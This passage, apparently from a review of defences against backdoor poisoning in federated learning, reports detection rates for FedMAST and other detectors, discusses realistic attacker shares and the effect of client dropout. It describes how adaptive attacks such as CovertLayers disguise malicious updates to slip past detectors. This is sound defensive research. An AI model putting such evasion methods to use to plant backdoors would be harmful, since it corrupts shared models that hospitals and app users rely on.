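| Constrain and Scale | 1 | 16% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 86% |
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 10% | 0% | 1.1% | 94% |
| BC-Layers | 1 | 15% | 0% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Layer-wise gradient alignment | 3 | 24% | 7.7% | 1.6% | 95% |
| Distributed backdoor | 4 | 4% | 0% | 0.9% | 90% |
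| 3DFed | 3 | 10% | 0% | 1.2% | 85% |

The drift test was essential against layer-wise gradient alignment, an attack that makes each layer of a malicious update point in nearly the same direction as in honest updates. Without the drift test, FedMAST caught only 30% of malicious updates, and the backdoor worked 24% of the time. Without the historical record, FedMAST caught 67%. When half the clients in each round used this attack, the backdoor worked 8% of the time on average and 14% in the last round.

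FedMAST can sometimes start without a record. In one test, a Constrain and Scale attack began in round 1, before FedMAST had any history. FedMAST accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds, when the backdoor reached a success rate of about 20%, and rejected all 98 after that. Constrain and Scale is relatively easy to detect, so FedMAST may still need an existing record against gradient alignment.

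Wrongful rejections were concentrated on a few honest clients. Across the six main tests, five clients' datasets accounted for 33% of wrongful rejections but only 6.5% of honest updates. The server rejected updates from these datasets 69% of the time. An unusual mix of classes doesn't seem to be the cause. In a test with more uneven data, the five worst-affected clients had about the same class balance as the other clients, yet the server rejected 83% of their updates.

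FedMAST was also tested against CovertLayers, an adaptive attack that extends BC-Layers. The attacker trains models on its own data to estimate what honest updates look like. It then mixes the malicious layers with honest ones, adds noise to the other layers, turns the whole update towards the honest average and adjusts its length. If the backdoor becomes too weak, the attacker relaxes the disguise step by step. FedMAST rejected every malicious update, and the backdoor worked about 1% of the time, compared with 26% against FLAME and 99% against AlignIns.

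That is good evidence that detection works against this attack, but the disguise was not very effective. The round, squeeze and history tests each caught at least 99.5% of the CovertLayers updates, although the attack was supposed to avoid leaving this kind of evidence. The attacker also didn't try to evade the drift test. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* leaves that to future work, along with attackers that return under new identities.

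The accuracy of FedMAST's finished models also needs an outside check. They reached 94% to 96% on CIFAR-10 with a network of about 270,000 parameters. Abacha and colleagues, using no defence and a standard ResNet-18 with about 40 times as many parameters, reached about 90%.

### How many attackers are realistic?

In most of these tests, an attacker controls 10% to 40% of the clients. Google trained its Gboard model on typing from 1.5 million users, so an attacker would need 300,000 phones to control 20% of the clients.

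Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that production systems face far smaller shares of malicious clients, and that simple defences are then enough. Dou and colleagues cite this work to explain why they didn't test shares above 40%, but its argument also casts doubt on their default of 30%.

When malicious clients are rare, a detector has less harm to prevent, so its false alarms matter more. If one phone in 1,000 is malicious and the server picks 100 per round, about nine rounds in ten contain no attacker. If the server also limits the length of each update, a lone attacker can contribute at most a hundredth of that limit to the average. A detector that flags 35% of honest clients when nobody attacks would therefore do more harm than good in most rounds. Even with the much lower error rates that FLDetector had against the Trim attack, only about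 2% of a detector's flags would be correct.

Backdoors are the main challenge to this argument, because an attacker doesn't have to outweigh honest clients on ordinary inputs. Neurotoxin, for example, changes parameters that honest clients rarely update, so their training doesn't erase the backdoor. In FedMAST's tests, one Neurotoxin attacker among ten clients achieved a 94% success rate against the trimmed mean, while the model's ordinary accuracy stayed at about 94%. This doesn't show that the 2022 argument is wrong for phones, because that attacker took part in every round, whereas an attacker with one phone in 1,000 would be absent from most of them.

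The result matters more for a federation of ten hospitals, where a single attacker makes up 10% of the clients and can take part in every round. Tests with 10% or 20% malicious clients are realistic for a small federation, though far-fetched for a keyboard app.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also co-wrote the survey by Khan and colleagues, which criticises researchers for using attacks that are too simple. The two criticisms are compatible, because a more realistic test for phones would have fewer attackers, each using a stronger attack.

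### Missed rounds and attacks together

Dou and colleagues tested how detectors cope when the server picks only some of the clients in each round:

| Share of clients picked | FLDetector, Trim | FLDetector, scaling | SafeFL clustering, Trim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 75% | 99% | 96% |
| 50% | 76% | 84% | 91% |
| 20% | 75% | 79% | 92% |

The figures are the share of clients classified correctly on CIFAR-10. Under the Trim attack, FLDetector lost most of its advantage over flagging nobody once clients missed a fifth of the rounds. Its ten-round window may be the reason. If the server picks each client with a probability of 80%, about 11% of clients take part in ten rounds in a row, so most records have a gap. SafeFL, which keeps no record of individual clients, lost less. But FLDetector's accuracy hardly changed under several other attacks, so gaps don't always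 matter this much.

Selecting clients at random is also an easier test than real dropout. Under random selection, the server has a record of which clients it picked, and every client is equally likely to be absent. Real absences can depend on a client's data or come in groups, and an attacker can cause them.

Some experiments combine missing or late clients with dishonest ones. Severi and colleagues blocked honest clients while others sent poisoned updates, and dSTAR's simulation combined slow honest clients with fast malicious ones. Both experiments mainly evaluated the finished model. The asynchronous tests of Kardam and Zeno++ come closer to testing detection because they counted how many honest updates each method rejected. To test a client record properly, researchers would need to report separate false positive rates for clients with good and poor attendance, under both random and deliberate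 dropouts.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Google's 2019 description of its production system and Meta's 2021 description of Papaya contain real data on dropout and lateness. Neither gives error rates for detecting malicious clients, so the evidence on detection in these sections comes from experiments with simulated attackers.

Those rates are hard to measure in a deployed system because nobody knows which clients are malicious. An operator could estimate the false negative rate by adding test clients that attack on purpose, ideally in a copy of the system so that they don't damage the real model. The estimate would apply only to the attacks the operator thought of.

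The false positive rate is easier to bound, because an operator can do it without identifying any attackers. Suppose a detector flags 6% of clients, and the operator is confident that at most 1% are malicious. Even if the detector caught every malicious client, it wrongly flagged at least 5% of the honest ones.
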